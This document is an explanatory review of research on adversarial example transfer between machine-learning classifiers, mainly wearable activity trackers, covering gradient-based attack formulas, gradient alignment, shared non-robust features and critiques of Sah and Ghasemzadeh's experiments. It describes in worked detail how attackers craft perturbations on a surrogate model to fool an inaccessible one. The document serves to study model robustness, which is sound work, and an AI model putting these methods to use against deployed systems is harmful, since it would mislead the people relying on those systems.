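# Shared attributes between source and target models as a condition for adversarial transfer

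## Adversarial examples and what two models can share

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. To compute one, an attacker usually needs access to a model's internals. Yet an adversarial example computed on one model often causes another model, which the attacker cannot inspect, to mislabel it too. Researchers call this transfer, and it means that keeping a model private does not by itself protect it from attack.

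Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2024) proposed a condition for transfer in *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems*, after experiments on wearable activity trackers, which use motion sensors to infer whether a person is walking, sitting or climbing stairs. They wrote that "the main requirement of adversarial transferability is to have shared knowledge" between the two systems. They argued that, whatever learning algorithm each system uses, shared knowledge is easier to achieve when the systems' data overlap in processing routines, sensor type, sensor location or population group. An attacker should therefore look for what the systems have in common and build adversarial examples that exploit it.

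The claim is that the source and target models must share knowledge for adversarial examples to transfer. Overlap in sensors, placement and so on only makes shared knowledge more likely, so two trackers of the same type on the same wrist could still lack it.

### How the attack works

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input, computes a probability for each label in a fixed set, and returns the label with the highest probability. The computation depends on numbers called the model's parameters, or weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the model on many labelled examples and adjusting them to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. A common choice of loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the correct label is "walking", the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives that label a probability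 of 0.9 and about 2.30 when it gives a probability of 0.1.

Training changes a model's weights to reduce the loss on fixed examples, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of this change. In most of this work, ε is the largest change allowed to any single number in the input, and all the numbers may change at once.

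The simplest attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, x' is the adversarial example and L is the loss. The input gradient ∇L contains one slope for each number in the input, showing how fast the loss rises as that number rises. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so the attack moves every number by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss.

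Goodfellow and his co-authors explained why such small changes are enough, using a model that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. For an input of 384 numbers, with weights that are all either 0.05 or −0.05 and an ε of 0.1, each change shifts the model's score by 0.005, but all 384 shifts are in the same direction and add up to 1.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift the score by about 0.1. This gap widens as the input includes more numbers.

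*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) extended the method to many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and trimming the result so that no input value ends up more than ε from its original value.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the wanted label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which makes that label more probable. Kurakin and his co-authors pointed out that untargeted success can be trivial on a large image collection, where the attack may only make the model confuse one breed of sled dog with another, whereas a targeted attack can make it label a dog as an airplane.

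What counts as a small change depends on the data. For photographs, with pixel values from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 or below, because people see such changes as slight noise if they see them at all. Sah and Ghasemzadeh used values of ε from 0.1 to 0.9 on motion data scaled from −1 to 1, so the largest value let the attacker change a reading by up to 45 percent of the whole scale. They acknowledged that nobody can judge by eye whether a motion signal is genuine, and that the right ε for such signals needs further study. A high success rate at ε = 0.9 is weaker evidence of a hidden flaw in a model than the same rate at 0.1.

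The success rate also depends on which inputs are counted. Sah and Ghasemzadeh report the share of adversarial examples that fool the target, leaving out inputs that the target already got wrong before any change and, for targeted attacks, inputs that already carried the wanted label. Goodfellow and colleagues report a plain error rate over all the altered inputs. The difference hardly matters for a digit recogniser that errs on one image in a hundred. But if a tracker mislabels 30 percent of ordinary recordings, an attack that had no effect would appear to succeed 30 percent of the time when measured by plain error rate.

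### Source, target and transfer

The formula needs the input gradient, and computing that gradient exactly requires the model's weights. An attacker with white-box access has the weights, architecture and training data. An attacker with black-box access knows little or nothing about how the model works but can often submit inputs and read the answers. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the many cases in between "gray-box", such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

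Transfer lets an attacker fool a model without access to its weights. The attacker computes an adversarial example on a source model, to which they have white-box access, and then presents it to the target model. In Sah and Ghasemzadeh's scenario, Bob fully controls one activity-recognition system and wants to fool another that belongs to Alice. He can compute examples on the model he already has, or he can send inputs to Alice's system, collect the labels it returns, and train a substitute on them to attack. A source model that stands in for the target is called a surrogate. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) recommended training the surrogate on the target's own labels where the attacker can get them, so that it approximates the target closely. In the wearable experiments, Bob instead uses a model he already has. The source and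 target learned from the same dataset when Sah and Ghasemzadeh compared different kinds of model, and from different data in their other experiments.

Szegedy and colleagues first reported transfer in neural networks in 2013. They found that networks with different architectures, and networks trained on different subsets of the same data, often mislabelled the same adversarial examples.

Adversarial examples can transfer better from one model to another than in the reverse direction. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained one network on ordinary handwritten digits and a second on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial digits. The second network misclassified 19.6 percent of the adversarial examples computed on the first, while the first misclassified 40.9 percent of those computed on the second. The attributes two models share are the same in both directions, so they cannot explain this difference,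 and something about each model separately must also matter.

### From a moving body to a label

The attributes in Sah and Ghasemzadeh's list belong to different stages of a tracker, which you can see by following a single reading through one system. One of their three datasets is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), for which 30 volunteers aged 19 to 48 wore a Samsung Galaxy S II phone at the waist.

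A volunteer climbs a flight of stairs carrying a phone. Fifty times a second, the phone's accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, so each reading is three numbers. These numbers reflect the climb, but also the person's gait, the phone's tilt and gravity.

Next, a median filter and then a low-pass filter with a corner frequency of 20 Hz remove noise, according to the dataset's notes, *Feature Selection* (2016). The median filter replaces each value with the middle value among its neighbours, which removes isolated spikes. The low-pass filter weakens rapid changes and leaves slow ones. Another filter, set at 0.3 Hz, separates the steady pull of gravity from body movement.

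The system then cuts the stream into windows of 128 readings, or 2.56 seconds. With three axes, each window holds 384 numbers. Each window overlaps the next by half, so our reading from the stairs falls in two of them. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020), an earlier version of their study, describes sliding windows as the most widely used way to divide such a signal, because they are simple and work in real time.

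Sah and Ghasemzadeh then rescale each dataset so that its values run from −1 to 1. This changes the physical size of a perturbation. Suppose one system's data run from −2 to 2 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and another's from −4 to 4 g. A change of 0.1 on the common scale is then 0.2 g in the first system and 0.4 g in the second.

Finally, the model classifies the window. A convolutional network, a type of neural network that learns patterns from raw signals, can take the 384 numbers directly. Other classifiers use summary statistics of the window, called features, and Sah and Ghasemzadeh computed 45 of them. Both kinds of model output one of six labels, and the correct one here is "walking upstairs".

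A second tracker could match this one or depart from it at every stage:

| Stage | How a second system can differ | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Wearer | Other people, with other gaits and habits | Population |
| Placement | Wrist, chest or ankle instead of waist | Sensor location |
| Measurement | Another device, another kind of sensor or another sampling rate | Sensor type |
| Filtering | Other cut-off frequencies, or no filter | Processing routine |
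| Windowing | Longer or shorter windows, other features | Processing routine |
| Scaling | Another range, or another method | Processing routine |
| Model | Another architecture or learning algorithm | Not among the four |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh held several of these constant. All three of their datasets have a sampling rate of 50 Hz, and they gave all three the same window length and scale. This was sensible, since a model built for 128 readings cannot accept 200, but it means their experiments don't show what happens when sampling, windowing or scaling differs. Noise removal was the only preprocessing step that varied between datasets, and it varied along with the wearers, the devices and much else.

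It also matters where the attacker adds the perturbation. In these experiments, the attacker adds it after any filtering, either to the scaled window or, where the models work from features, to the features themselves. Shared processing would matter more to an attacker who could only disturb the signal at the sensor than to Bob, because the perturbation would have to get through every later stage. For example, a perturbation that pushed successive readings alternately up and down would oscillate at 25 Hz, and the 20 Hz filter would remove most of it.

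### Three senses of "shared knowledge"

"Shared knowledge" can mean similar mappings from inputs to labels that two models have learned, attributes that the systems have in common (such as a sensor or a group of wearers), or what the attacker knows about the target. Sah and Ghasemzadeh's argument connects these meanings through three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: common attributes tend to produce similar mappings, similar mappings let an attack transfer, and an attacker who knows the attributes can use them to choose a source model.

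Similar mappings are the sense of "shared attributes" closest to their own explanation, which is that transfer varies with how far the two systems share a mapping between inputs and outputs. They gauge this by testing one model on the other's data. If a model trained on chest data labels ankle data badly, the two mappings presumably differ. The test is reasonable but indirect, because it measures agreement on ordinary recordings, while an attack depends on how the models respond to altered ones. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) compares the models' input gradients instead, which is closer to what the attack formula uses.

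Common attributes are facts about devices, people and procedures, and one can often establish them without inspecting either model. Sah and Ghasemzadeh treat them as properties of a dataset and conclude that similarity between datasets is the main reason for transfer. But when they trained six kinds of model on a single dataset recorded in daily life, attacks transferred less well than on data from more controlled settings, even though all six shared every attribute on their list. They suggest that noise in the recordings led the algorithms to learn different mappings, which would mean that common attributes are not always enough.

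An attack can transfer because of a similarity between the models that the attacker does not know about, so the attacker's knowledge should be considered separately. Demontis and colleagues divide this knowledge into four parts: the training data, the set of input features, the learning algorithm (with the objective it minimises) and the learned parameters. Their black-box attacker knows the features but cannot query the target. Sah and Ghasemzadeh's black-box attacker can query the target and is assumed to know nothing else about it, although in practice the adversarial examples already match the target's input format, either as windows of the right length and scale or as the same 45 features. Two studies can therefore both report black-box transfer while giving the attacker different knowledge and access.

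The advice to attackers is hard to follow, because Bob cannot exploit what his system has in common with Alice's unless he knows or can guess what that is, and under the study's threat model he knows nothing about her training data, algorithm or settings. The experiments do not test the advice either. Sah and Ghasemzadeh relied mainly on five standard attack methods, none of which uses the attributes the two systems share, and they created the overlap themselves through their choice of data. They inferred the advice from where transfer turned out to be high.

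## Why overlap between two models lets an attack carry over

Sah and Ghasemzadeh attributed transfer to a shared mapping between inputs and labels, but they did not determine how two mappings must be alike. Researchers studying image and malware classifiers have answered this question in two ways, by comparing the models' input gradients and by looking for patterns in the training data that lead separately trained models to make the same mistakes.

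### What the input gradients determine

Demontis and colleagues derived a formula for the damage that a transferred perturbation does. Their derivation is simplest if ε limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, rather than the largest single change. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss L changes almost linearly:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · g

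Here g is the target's input gradient, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The attacker does not know g, and so moves a distance ε along the source's input gradient, ĝ. This makes δ equal to ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖, where ‖ĝ‖ is the length of ĝ. Substituting it gives:

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. An attacker with white-box access to the target would move along g itself and raise the loss by ε · ‖g‖, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box damage that survives the transfer.

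Demontis and colleagues use three quantities to explain transfer: the size of the target's gradient (‖g‖), the alignment (cos θ), and the variability of the source's loss. Variability is how much retraining the source on a fresh sample of the same kind of data changes its loss at a given point. If the loss changes a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of the source's training set that the target does not share.

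The formula may also explain why Goodfellow and colleagues found that attacks transferred better in one direction than in the other. The cosine is the same in both directions, but one model's gradients can be longer than the other's.

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on images of handwritten 8s and 9s and on benign and malicious Android apps. They used photographs of faces only to study attacks that tamper with training data. For the digits, they trained each target on 5,900 images and each source on a different 5,900. The models were linear and nonlinear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests, each in a more complex and a less complex version.

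The better aligned two models were, the more similar their perturbations were, and the closer a transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack. Both correlations were statistically significant. Source models trained on a fifth of the source data worked about as well as those trained on all of it, so an attacker may need only a modest amount of similar data.

Random forests do not fit the formula. They combine many decision trees, whose output jumps at fixed thresholds, so they have no useful gradient to align with. Small perturbations computed on other models still fooled them. One tree decided between 8 and 9 by checking whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that alters almost every pixel will cross a threshold in most of the trees. The forests held up much better on the Android apps, where the attacker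 could change only a few features. Some transfer therefore comes from the target's own fragility and requires little similarity between the models.

### A sensor turned by a quarter

Suppose a tracker's input is two numbers, the acceleration along two perpendicular axes. The source's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so with an ε of 0.15, the attacker's perturbation is (0.09, 0.12).

If the target's gradient is (4, 3), its cosine with the source gradient (3, 4) is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5), or 0.96. The perturbation raises the target's loss by about 0.72, compared with 0.75 for a white-box attack. If the target chooses between two labels and gave the correct one a probability of 0.9 before the attack, its loss was 0.11. The attack raises the loss to about 0.83, which is above the 0.69 threshold at which the target starts choosing the wrong label.

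A target could also learn exactly the same rule as the source, but from a device rotated a quarter-turn from the source's. A push that the source's device records as (3, 4) appears on this device as (−4, 3), so the target's gradient is (−4, 3). The cosine between the two gradients is (−12 + 12) / 25, or 0, so to a first approximation the attack has no effect on the target.

The attacker can fix this by rotating the perturbation by the same quarter-turn, to (−0.12, 0.09). The loss then rises by 0.48 + 0.27 = 0.75, the full white-box effect. An attack's success can therefore depend on whether the attacker knows how the device sits on the body, and an attacker who doesn't know may wrongly conclude that the two models have nothing in common.

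The attacker needs the correction only because they add the perturbation digitally. If they pushed the wearer's body in the right direction instead, the target's sensor would already record the push in its own coordinates.

When the limit applies to the largest single change, as in most of the wearable experiments, the same ε gives a perturbation of (0.15, 0.15). This raises the loss of the target with gradient (4, 3) as much as a white-box attack would, because the signs of the source and target gradients agree. It lowers the turned target's loss by 0.15, making that model more confident in the correct label.

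Moving a tracker from waist to wrist changes its motion as well as its orientation, since a wrist swings in ways that a waist does not. No rotation converts one recording into the other, so the example is the most favourable case for an attacker who knows the placement.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for two networks that compute the same function but whose internal representations differ by a rotation. A perturbation of the input does the same damage to both networks, but when a perturbation of the internal representation is computed on one network and added to the other, its effect is multiplied by the cosine of an angle set by the rotation. For a random rotation of a representation with 512 numbers, that cosine is typically about 0.035 in size and is as likely to be negative as positive.

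They also trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Input perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers outside the set they were computed on, whereas perturbations of internal layers mostly failed on those classifiers. Image classifiers all receive the same grid of pixels, but trackers share input coordinates only if the devices have the same orientation. An attack on a turned tracker's input can therefore fail for the same reason as an attack on another network's internal layers: the coordinates don't match.

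### How far alignment predicts success

The formula describes one small step from the original input, but many attacks take several. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) ran ten-step attacks between eight pairs of image classifiers, with and without random resizing of the image at each step. They tested whether changes in alignment predicted which images had a different outcome with resizing. The change in alignment at the original image did not predict this in any pair. The change in average alignment over the ten steps predicted it in all eight, but with a median correlation of only 0.22. Their best measure reached 0.34, which explains about 12 percent of the variation. Average alignment did move in the same direction as the overall success rate in every pair, so it is a better guide to how a pair of models behaves overall than to the outcome for any single input.

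*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) reports no relation between alignment and damage across a handful of model pairs (rank correlation 0.20, p = 0.70). This is weak evidence against the formula, because the researchers later attributed the null result to how they had fitted their surrogate. It is harder to dismiss their finding that transferred attacks still affected two of the targets, much as they affected the random forests, even though alignment with those two was no better than chance.

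### Simpler source models

For each learning algorithm compared on the digits, the less complex version was the better source of attacks on average across a range of targets. The best source therefore need not be the model most like the target. Demontis and colleagues, who ran the comparison, made the models simpler mainly through regularisation, which penalises a model for fitting its training data too closely. The simpler models' losses varied less from one training set to another, and their gradients were on average better aligned with the targets'.

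Later work has studied this in much larger networks. Neural networks tend to fit their data with simple functions, which is known as simplicity bias. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) strengthened this bias by smoothing the activation function, the step that makes a network nonlinear. They used two networks from OpenAI's CLIP family that differed in depth but shared their earlier training on images and captions. They smoothed the source network to several degrees and left the target unmodified.

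The smoothest sources gave the strongest attacks, but not by much. They lowered the target's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points more than the unmodified source did in one direction, and by 1.0 more in the other. In one case, slight smoothing weakened the attack by 0.75 points. Each accuracy was measured on 5,000 adversarial examples, so sampling alone gives an error of about 0.7 points. The results agree with those of Demontis and colleagues, but they do not show that simplicity matters much in networks of this kind. Training a source to resist attacks, which also tends to smooth its gradients, can make a far larger difference. Jiang and Chen measured average success rates of 76 percent from one such source and 44 percent from an ordinary one.

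### Fragile patterns that many models learn

The gradient formula describes two given models but does not explain why training should align them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the data causes this alignment. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if this number correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can remove or reverse the correlation.

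Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model will use non-robust features alongside the ones a person would recognise. For example, a model in an activity tracker might use a faint vibration that accompanies stair-climbing. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same non-robust features. A perturbation that reverses a shared feature for one model will also reverse it for the other.

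Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a class, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary model assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A photograph that still looked like a cat to a person might now be labeled "deer". They trained a new model on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

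With randomly chosen new classes, the new model got 63.3 percent of the test photographs right, compared with 95.3 percent for ordinary training and 10 percent for guessing. With a fixed replacement for each class, such as deer for every cat, the model still scored 43.7 percent. The second result is more telling, because a model that learned only from what people can see would call cats deer and score close to zero. The new model must have learned something real about deer from the perturbations.

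Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-replacement images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples from ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained model of that architecture. Five architectures are a small sample, but the result links transfer to how well an architecture learns from these images, which researchers can measure separately. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the relabelling experiment to five sets of medical images and reports useful non-robust features in them too.

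In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) objected that the perturbations might also add faint traces of robust features. He calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 points of accuracy in a random-label version of the experiment. The objection is weaker for the fixed-label version, where the robust features of the original class consistently point to the wrong answer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions the distinction between robust and non-robust features, arguing that both rely on the same underlying patterns. That would change how we interpret the features, but two models could still share them.

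### Adversarial examples that fool only one model

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an adversarial example need not use shared features. He attacked one CIFAR-10 model while requiring ten others, trained the same way from different starting weights, to keep giving the correct label. Each step of the attack lowered the first model's loss for the chosen wrong label and the other models' average loss for the correct one.

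The resulting examples fooled the first model 98.6 percent of the time, almost as often as a standard attack. But they made a newly trained model give the wanted label only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for the standard attack. They also failed the relabelling test, since a model trained on them scored 2.5 percent on ordinary photographs, compared with 23.7 percent for one trained on standard adversarial examples in the same setup.

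The reply rules out the view that every adversarial example exploits a shared feature, a view Ilyas and colleagues say they never held. It strengthens their explanation of transfer, since the examples that did not transfer were also the ones from which a new model could learn nothing useful. Nakkiran's models had the same architecture, training data and training method, yet an attack could still exploit a flaw that only one of them had, so shared attributes do not guarantee that an attack will transfer.

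Standard attacks produce some adversarial examples that exploit features shared between models and others that exploit flaws peculiar to the attacked model. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more copies of the attacked model from different starting weights and measured how far each perturbation shifted the copies' average output. At small perturbation budgets (ε), a sizeable share of the successful examples barely shifted it, which suggests that they exploited a flaw peculiar to the attacked model. At larger budgets, most examples exploited features that the copies shared. A larger ε can therefore improve transfer by making attacks more likely to exploit shared features, as well as by strengthening the perturbation.

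Their measure is itself a form of transfer, so it cannot independently show that shared features cause transfer. But they also checked it by randomly flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring the images. Standard adversarial examples kept the intended label 95.1 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for examples made by Nakkiran's method.

### When the same data lead to different models

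*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) examines how training data shape what models share. A network often has to represent more features than it has internal dimensions, so it stores them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A perturbation aimed at one feature then disturbs others, and the way the features are arranged determines which perturbations work. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also attributes adversarial examples at least partly to superposition, based on experiments with toy models and an image network.

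Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on the artificial task of finding the class with the most evidence in its favour. Within each condition, the networks differed only in their starting weights. When the evidence for each class varied independently, the networks arranged the classes in different ways, and 5 percent of attacks transferred. When the classes were correlated in pairs, 33 percent transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98 percent transferred.

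The 5 percent result is evidence against the idea that shared attributes are enough for transfer. Those networks had the same task, architecture and kind of data. Each was more than 95 percent accurate, so any two must have agreed on at least 90 percent of ordinary inputs. Their mappings would have scored as very similar on Sah and Ghasemzadeh's check, which tests one model on the other's data. Natural data may constrain models more tightly than the artificial task did. Stevinson and colleagues found closely matching arrangements in CIFAR-10 image classifiers trained from different starting weights, although the transfer rates above come from the artificial task.

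### What to expect when something differs

The two accounts are compatible, but they give different kinds of prediction.

| What differs | Gradient alignment | Shared non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Transfer falls as the gradients turn apart, which someone must measure | Transfer survives if both datasets contain the same fragile patterns |
| Architecture | Transfer can survive if the gradients stay aligned | Transfer survives to the extent that both architectures learn the same patterns |
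| Processing | Transfer depends on how the processing stretches, turns or removes parts of the gradient | Transfer falls if one system's processing removes a pattern that the other relies on |

The gradient account describes the effect of processing more precisely. If the target multiplies every reading by the same constant before classifying it, the length of its gradient changes, but the cosine between the two models' gradients does not. Multiplying each axis by a different constant also changes the gradient's direction. A filter removes part of the gradient. If half of the source gradient's squared length lies in frequencies that the target filters out, and the attacker adds the perturbation before that filter, the cosine cannot exceed 0.71. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes a similar loss in image systems, where much of a perturbation can cancel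 out if it relies on pixels that the target later smooths or ignores.

The feature account is more useful when an attacker has to choose a source without seeing the target. The attacker cannot compute the cosine without the target's gradient, but may know that the two systems learned from the same kind of recording. That knowledge is not always enough. The turned tracker had learned every pattern the source had, but the attack failed until the attacker converted it to the target's coordinates.

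## Activity trackers on different people and different parts of the body

To find out which attributes matter for transfer, Sah and Ghasemzadeh compared pairs of activity trackers that differed in learning algorithm, wearer or position on the body. They also compared trackers built from separate datasets, where the people, placement, devices and processing could all differ at once.

### The recordings and the attacks

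The UCI recordings, made in a laboratory with a phone at the waist, provide 10,299 windows from 30 people. MHEALTH has 5,133 windows from ten volunteers who performed 12 activities outside the laboratory, each wearing identical sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. Sah and Ghasemzadeh dropped one activity, jumping, because it had too few windows. For the third dataset, Daily Log, seven people carried a phone and a smartwatch through their ordinary day and chose where to wear them. The experiments use 16,434 of its windows, divided equally among six activities. Noise had been removed from the UCI and MHEALTH recordings but not from Daily Log.

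Three of the five attacks follow the input gradient: the single-step attack, an iterative version with 50 steps, and a momentum version that carries part of each step's direction over to the next. The saliency-map attack changes only the few input values that most affect the output. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that makes the source mislabel the input. The resulting example is barely past the point where the source's label changes, so a slightly different target may still label it correctly.

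The budgets were 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9. In an appendix, Sah and Ghasemzadeh argue that the iterative attacks stay close to the original signal even at the largest budget, because each step moves a reading by at most 0.018. Their plots show the iterative attacks changing the signal less than the single-step attack does. But small steps do not guarantee a small total change, since 50 steps of 0.018 in the same direction add up to 0.9.

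How successes were counted is uncertain, because the two versions of the study describe it differently. The 2024 article leaves out windows that the target model already mislabelled before any change, whereas the 2020 preprint by Sah and Ghasemzadeh describes dividing all mislabelled adversarial examples by all samples. Both versions print the same tables for transfer between datasets, so the two descriptions can hardly both be right. The later one is probably correct, because some untargeted scores in those tables are as low as 0.03 percent. Under the earlier description, a score that low would mean that a model trained on one dataset correctly labelled practically every window from another.

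### One dataset, six learning algorithms

As a baseline, Sah and Ghasemzadeh changed only the learning algorithm. They trained six kinds of model on summary features of the same data, then computed adversarial examples on one of them, a small neural network, with ε set to 0.5. The targets were the other five models, which were a support vector machine, logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree and a random forest.

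On the UCI data, the iterative attack fooled these five targets 84 to 90 percent of the time when any wrong label counted, and 25 to 42 percent of the time when the label had to be "sitting". The momentum attack had about the same untargeted success, but its targeted success ranged from 21 percent on the decision tree to 69 percent on logistic regression. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled its source model every time but the other models only 7 to 44 percent of the time, as expected, since it stops at the smallest change that fools the source.

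A model that chose randomly among the six labels would be wrong 83 percent of the time, so a perturbation that merely scrambled the features could score almost as well as the untargeted rate of 84 to 90 percent. Random answers would be "sitting" only 17 percent of the time, so the targeted rates are better evidence that these algorithms share something with the neural network.

Transfer between the six models was weaker on Daily Log. The iterative attack succeeded 52 to 55 percent of the time against four of the targets and 80 percent of the time against the decision tree. At most about 6 percent of its targeted examples worked on any one target.

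On the UCI data, attacks computed on the decision tree fooled it only about 40 percent of the time, while attacks computed on the neural network fooled the tree 86 percent of the time. An attacker with full access to the tree would therefore have done better to compute attacks on the neural network and transfer them to the tree.

### Models trained on different people

For transfer between people, Sah and Ghasemzadeh split each dataset's participants at random into two groups and trained one model on each. Both models were convolutional networks of the same design, and both worked from raw windows. Each was at least 81 percent accurate on its own group's data, but less accurate on the other group's:

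| Dataset | People in source and target groups | Source model's accuracy on target group | Target model's accuracy on source group |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | 15 and 15 | 61% | 62% |
| MHEALTH | 5 and 5 | 67% | 81% |
| Daily Log | 3 and 4 | 25% | 34% |

Untargeted attacks transferred strongly between the groups in UCI and MHEALTH, and less well in Daily Log. Targeted attacks were unsuccessful in all three datasets, and in Daily Log they failed at every budget. The target label was "walking" for MHEALTH and "sitting" for UCI and Daily Log.

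Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute this failure to slight differences in how people walk, sit, stand and run, which show up in the recordings. A model therefore learns some patterns that everyone shares and others specific to the people in its training data. This could explain why only the targeted attacks failed. An untargeted attack only has to move a window away from the patterns for the correct activity, whereas a targeted attack has to match what the target model learned about sitting from a different group of people.

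The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing two identical networks trained on different recordings of the same people, which the study did not do. If targeted attacks also failed between those networks, gait would explain little of the failure. The study's comparison between algorithms is not a substitute, because it used summary features instead of raw windows, and each target was a different type of model. Even in that comparison, where the source and target models shared everyone's recordings, targeted attacks succeeded much less often than untargeted ones.

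Splitting data by person can also introduce differences in sensor placement. Daily Log's participants chose where to wear their devices, so its two groups may have differed in placement as well as gait. *NoisyFlow*, a paper on sharing medical data between institutions, lists variation in sensor placement, physiology and behaviour as reasons why wearable models often do worse on a new person. Any of these could explain the weak transfer in Daily Log.

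### Chest, wrist and ankle

MHEALTH's volunteers wore all three sensors at once, so Sah and Ghasemzadeh could change the placement while keeping the people, activities and type of device the same. They trained a network on the data from each position and tested three pairs:

| Source and target | Source model's accuracy on target's data | Target model's accuracy on source's data | Untargeted success | Targeted success ("sitting") |
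|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest to left ankle | 12% | 19% | 0 to 40% | Almost 0% |
| Right wrist to chest | 19% | 24% | Up to more than 90% | Up to 80% |
| Left ankle to right wrist | 22% | 20% | Up to 98% | About 0% |

The success rates cover all five attacks and all four budgets, which is why they vary so much within a pair.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh concluded that attacks transfer better between sensors that are close together on the body. They count the wrist and chest as near each other and the ankle as far from both. The targeted results fit this conclusion, but untargeted attacks from ankle to wrist did about as well as those between wrist and chest. When a person stands with their arms down, the wrist is closer to the ankle than the chest is. That might explain why untargeted attacks from ankle to wrist did better than those from chest to ankle, but it doesn't explain why targeted attacks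 from ankle to wrist failed.

How the body parts move may matter more than how far apart they are. When people walk, the right arm swings forward with the left leg, so the right wrist and left ankle both complete one cycle every two steps, while the chest rises and falls with each step. The tracker's orientation could also matter, as it did for the tracker rotated a quarter turn. The experiments cannot separate the effects of movement and orientation from the effect of distance.

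They also test each pair in only one direction, and each pair has a different target. If the ankle model were harder to fool than the other two, transfer to it would look poor from any source, including the chest.

Every model also performed badly on data from another body position. The targets correctly labelled only 19 to 24 percent of the unaltered windows from the source's position, compared with about 9 percent for guessing among 11 activities. If the untargeted scores exclude windows that the target already mislabelled, they describe only about a fifth of the data, and the 98 percent score from ankle to wrist comes from at most about 1,000 windows. An attacker who wanted a wrong label would not need to perturb the other four-fifths, because the wrist model already mislabelled those ankle recordings.

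The most striking result, the 80 percent targeted success from wrist to chest, may not reflect anything that the two models share. A model may assign most inputs unlike its training data to a single label, and for the chest model that label could be "sitting". The count excludes windows that the chest model labelled "sitting" before the attack, which rules out the simplest form of the problem. But a large perturbation could make the remaining wrist recordings even less like chest data, and so push them into the same default label. The attack would then have reached its target by accident. A default label other than "sitting" in the wrist model could also explain the ankle-to-wrist results, because almost any perturbation would then produce a wrong answer, but rarely the target label.

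Two tests could check this. One is to add random noise of the same size to the wrist recordings and measure how often the chest model predicts "sitting". The other is to repeat the attack with "walking" as the wanted label. If the chest model still predicted "sitting", its default label would be the likely cause. Sah and Ghasemzadeh report neither test and used only one wanted label for each pair.

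### Noise, repetition and realistic budgets

Random noise would be a useful control in the other experiments too. Sah and Ghasemzadeh cite earlier work showing that adversarial perturbations cause far more errors than random noise, even when the noise is much larger. But they did not measure the effect of noise on their own models. Some of those models received data from unfamiliar people or parts of the body, so noise alone might have caused many errors.

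The size of the budgets makes this more important. If a tracker's readings run from −2 to 2 g, an ε of 0.5 lets an attack shift any of them by 1 g, the full pull of gravity. A tracker can tell standing from lying down largely by which axis gravity falls along, so such an attack could replace one posture's signal with another's.

In recognising activities from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals, the success of transfer can depend heavily on the perturbation budget. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) reports untargeted transfer between different models trained on the same dataset. On one dataset, the success rate was 0.2 percent when the signal had 10,000 times the power of the perturbation, and 22.1 percent when it had about three times the power. The 22.1 percent figure has a spread of 17.1 points, so any single pair of models could have given a very different result.

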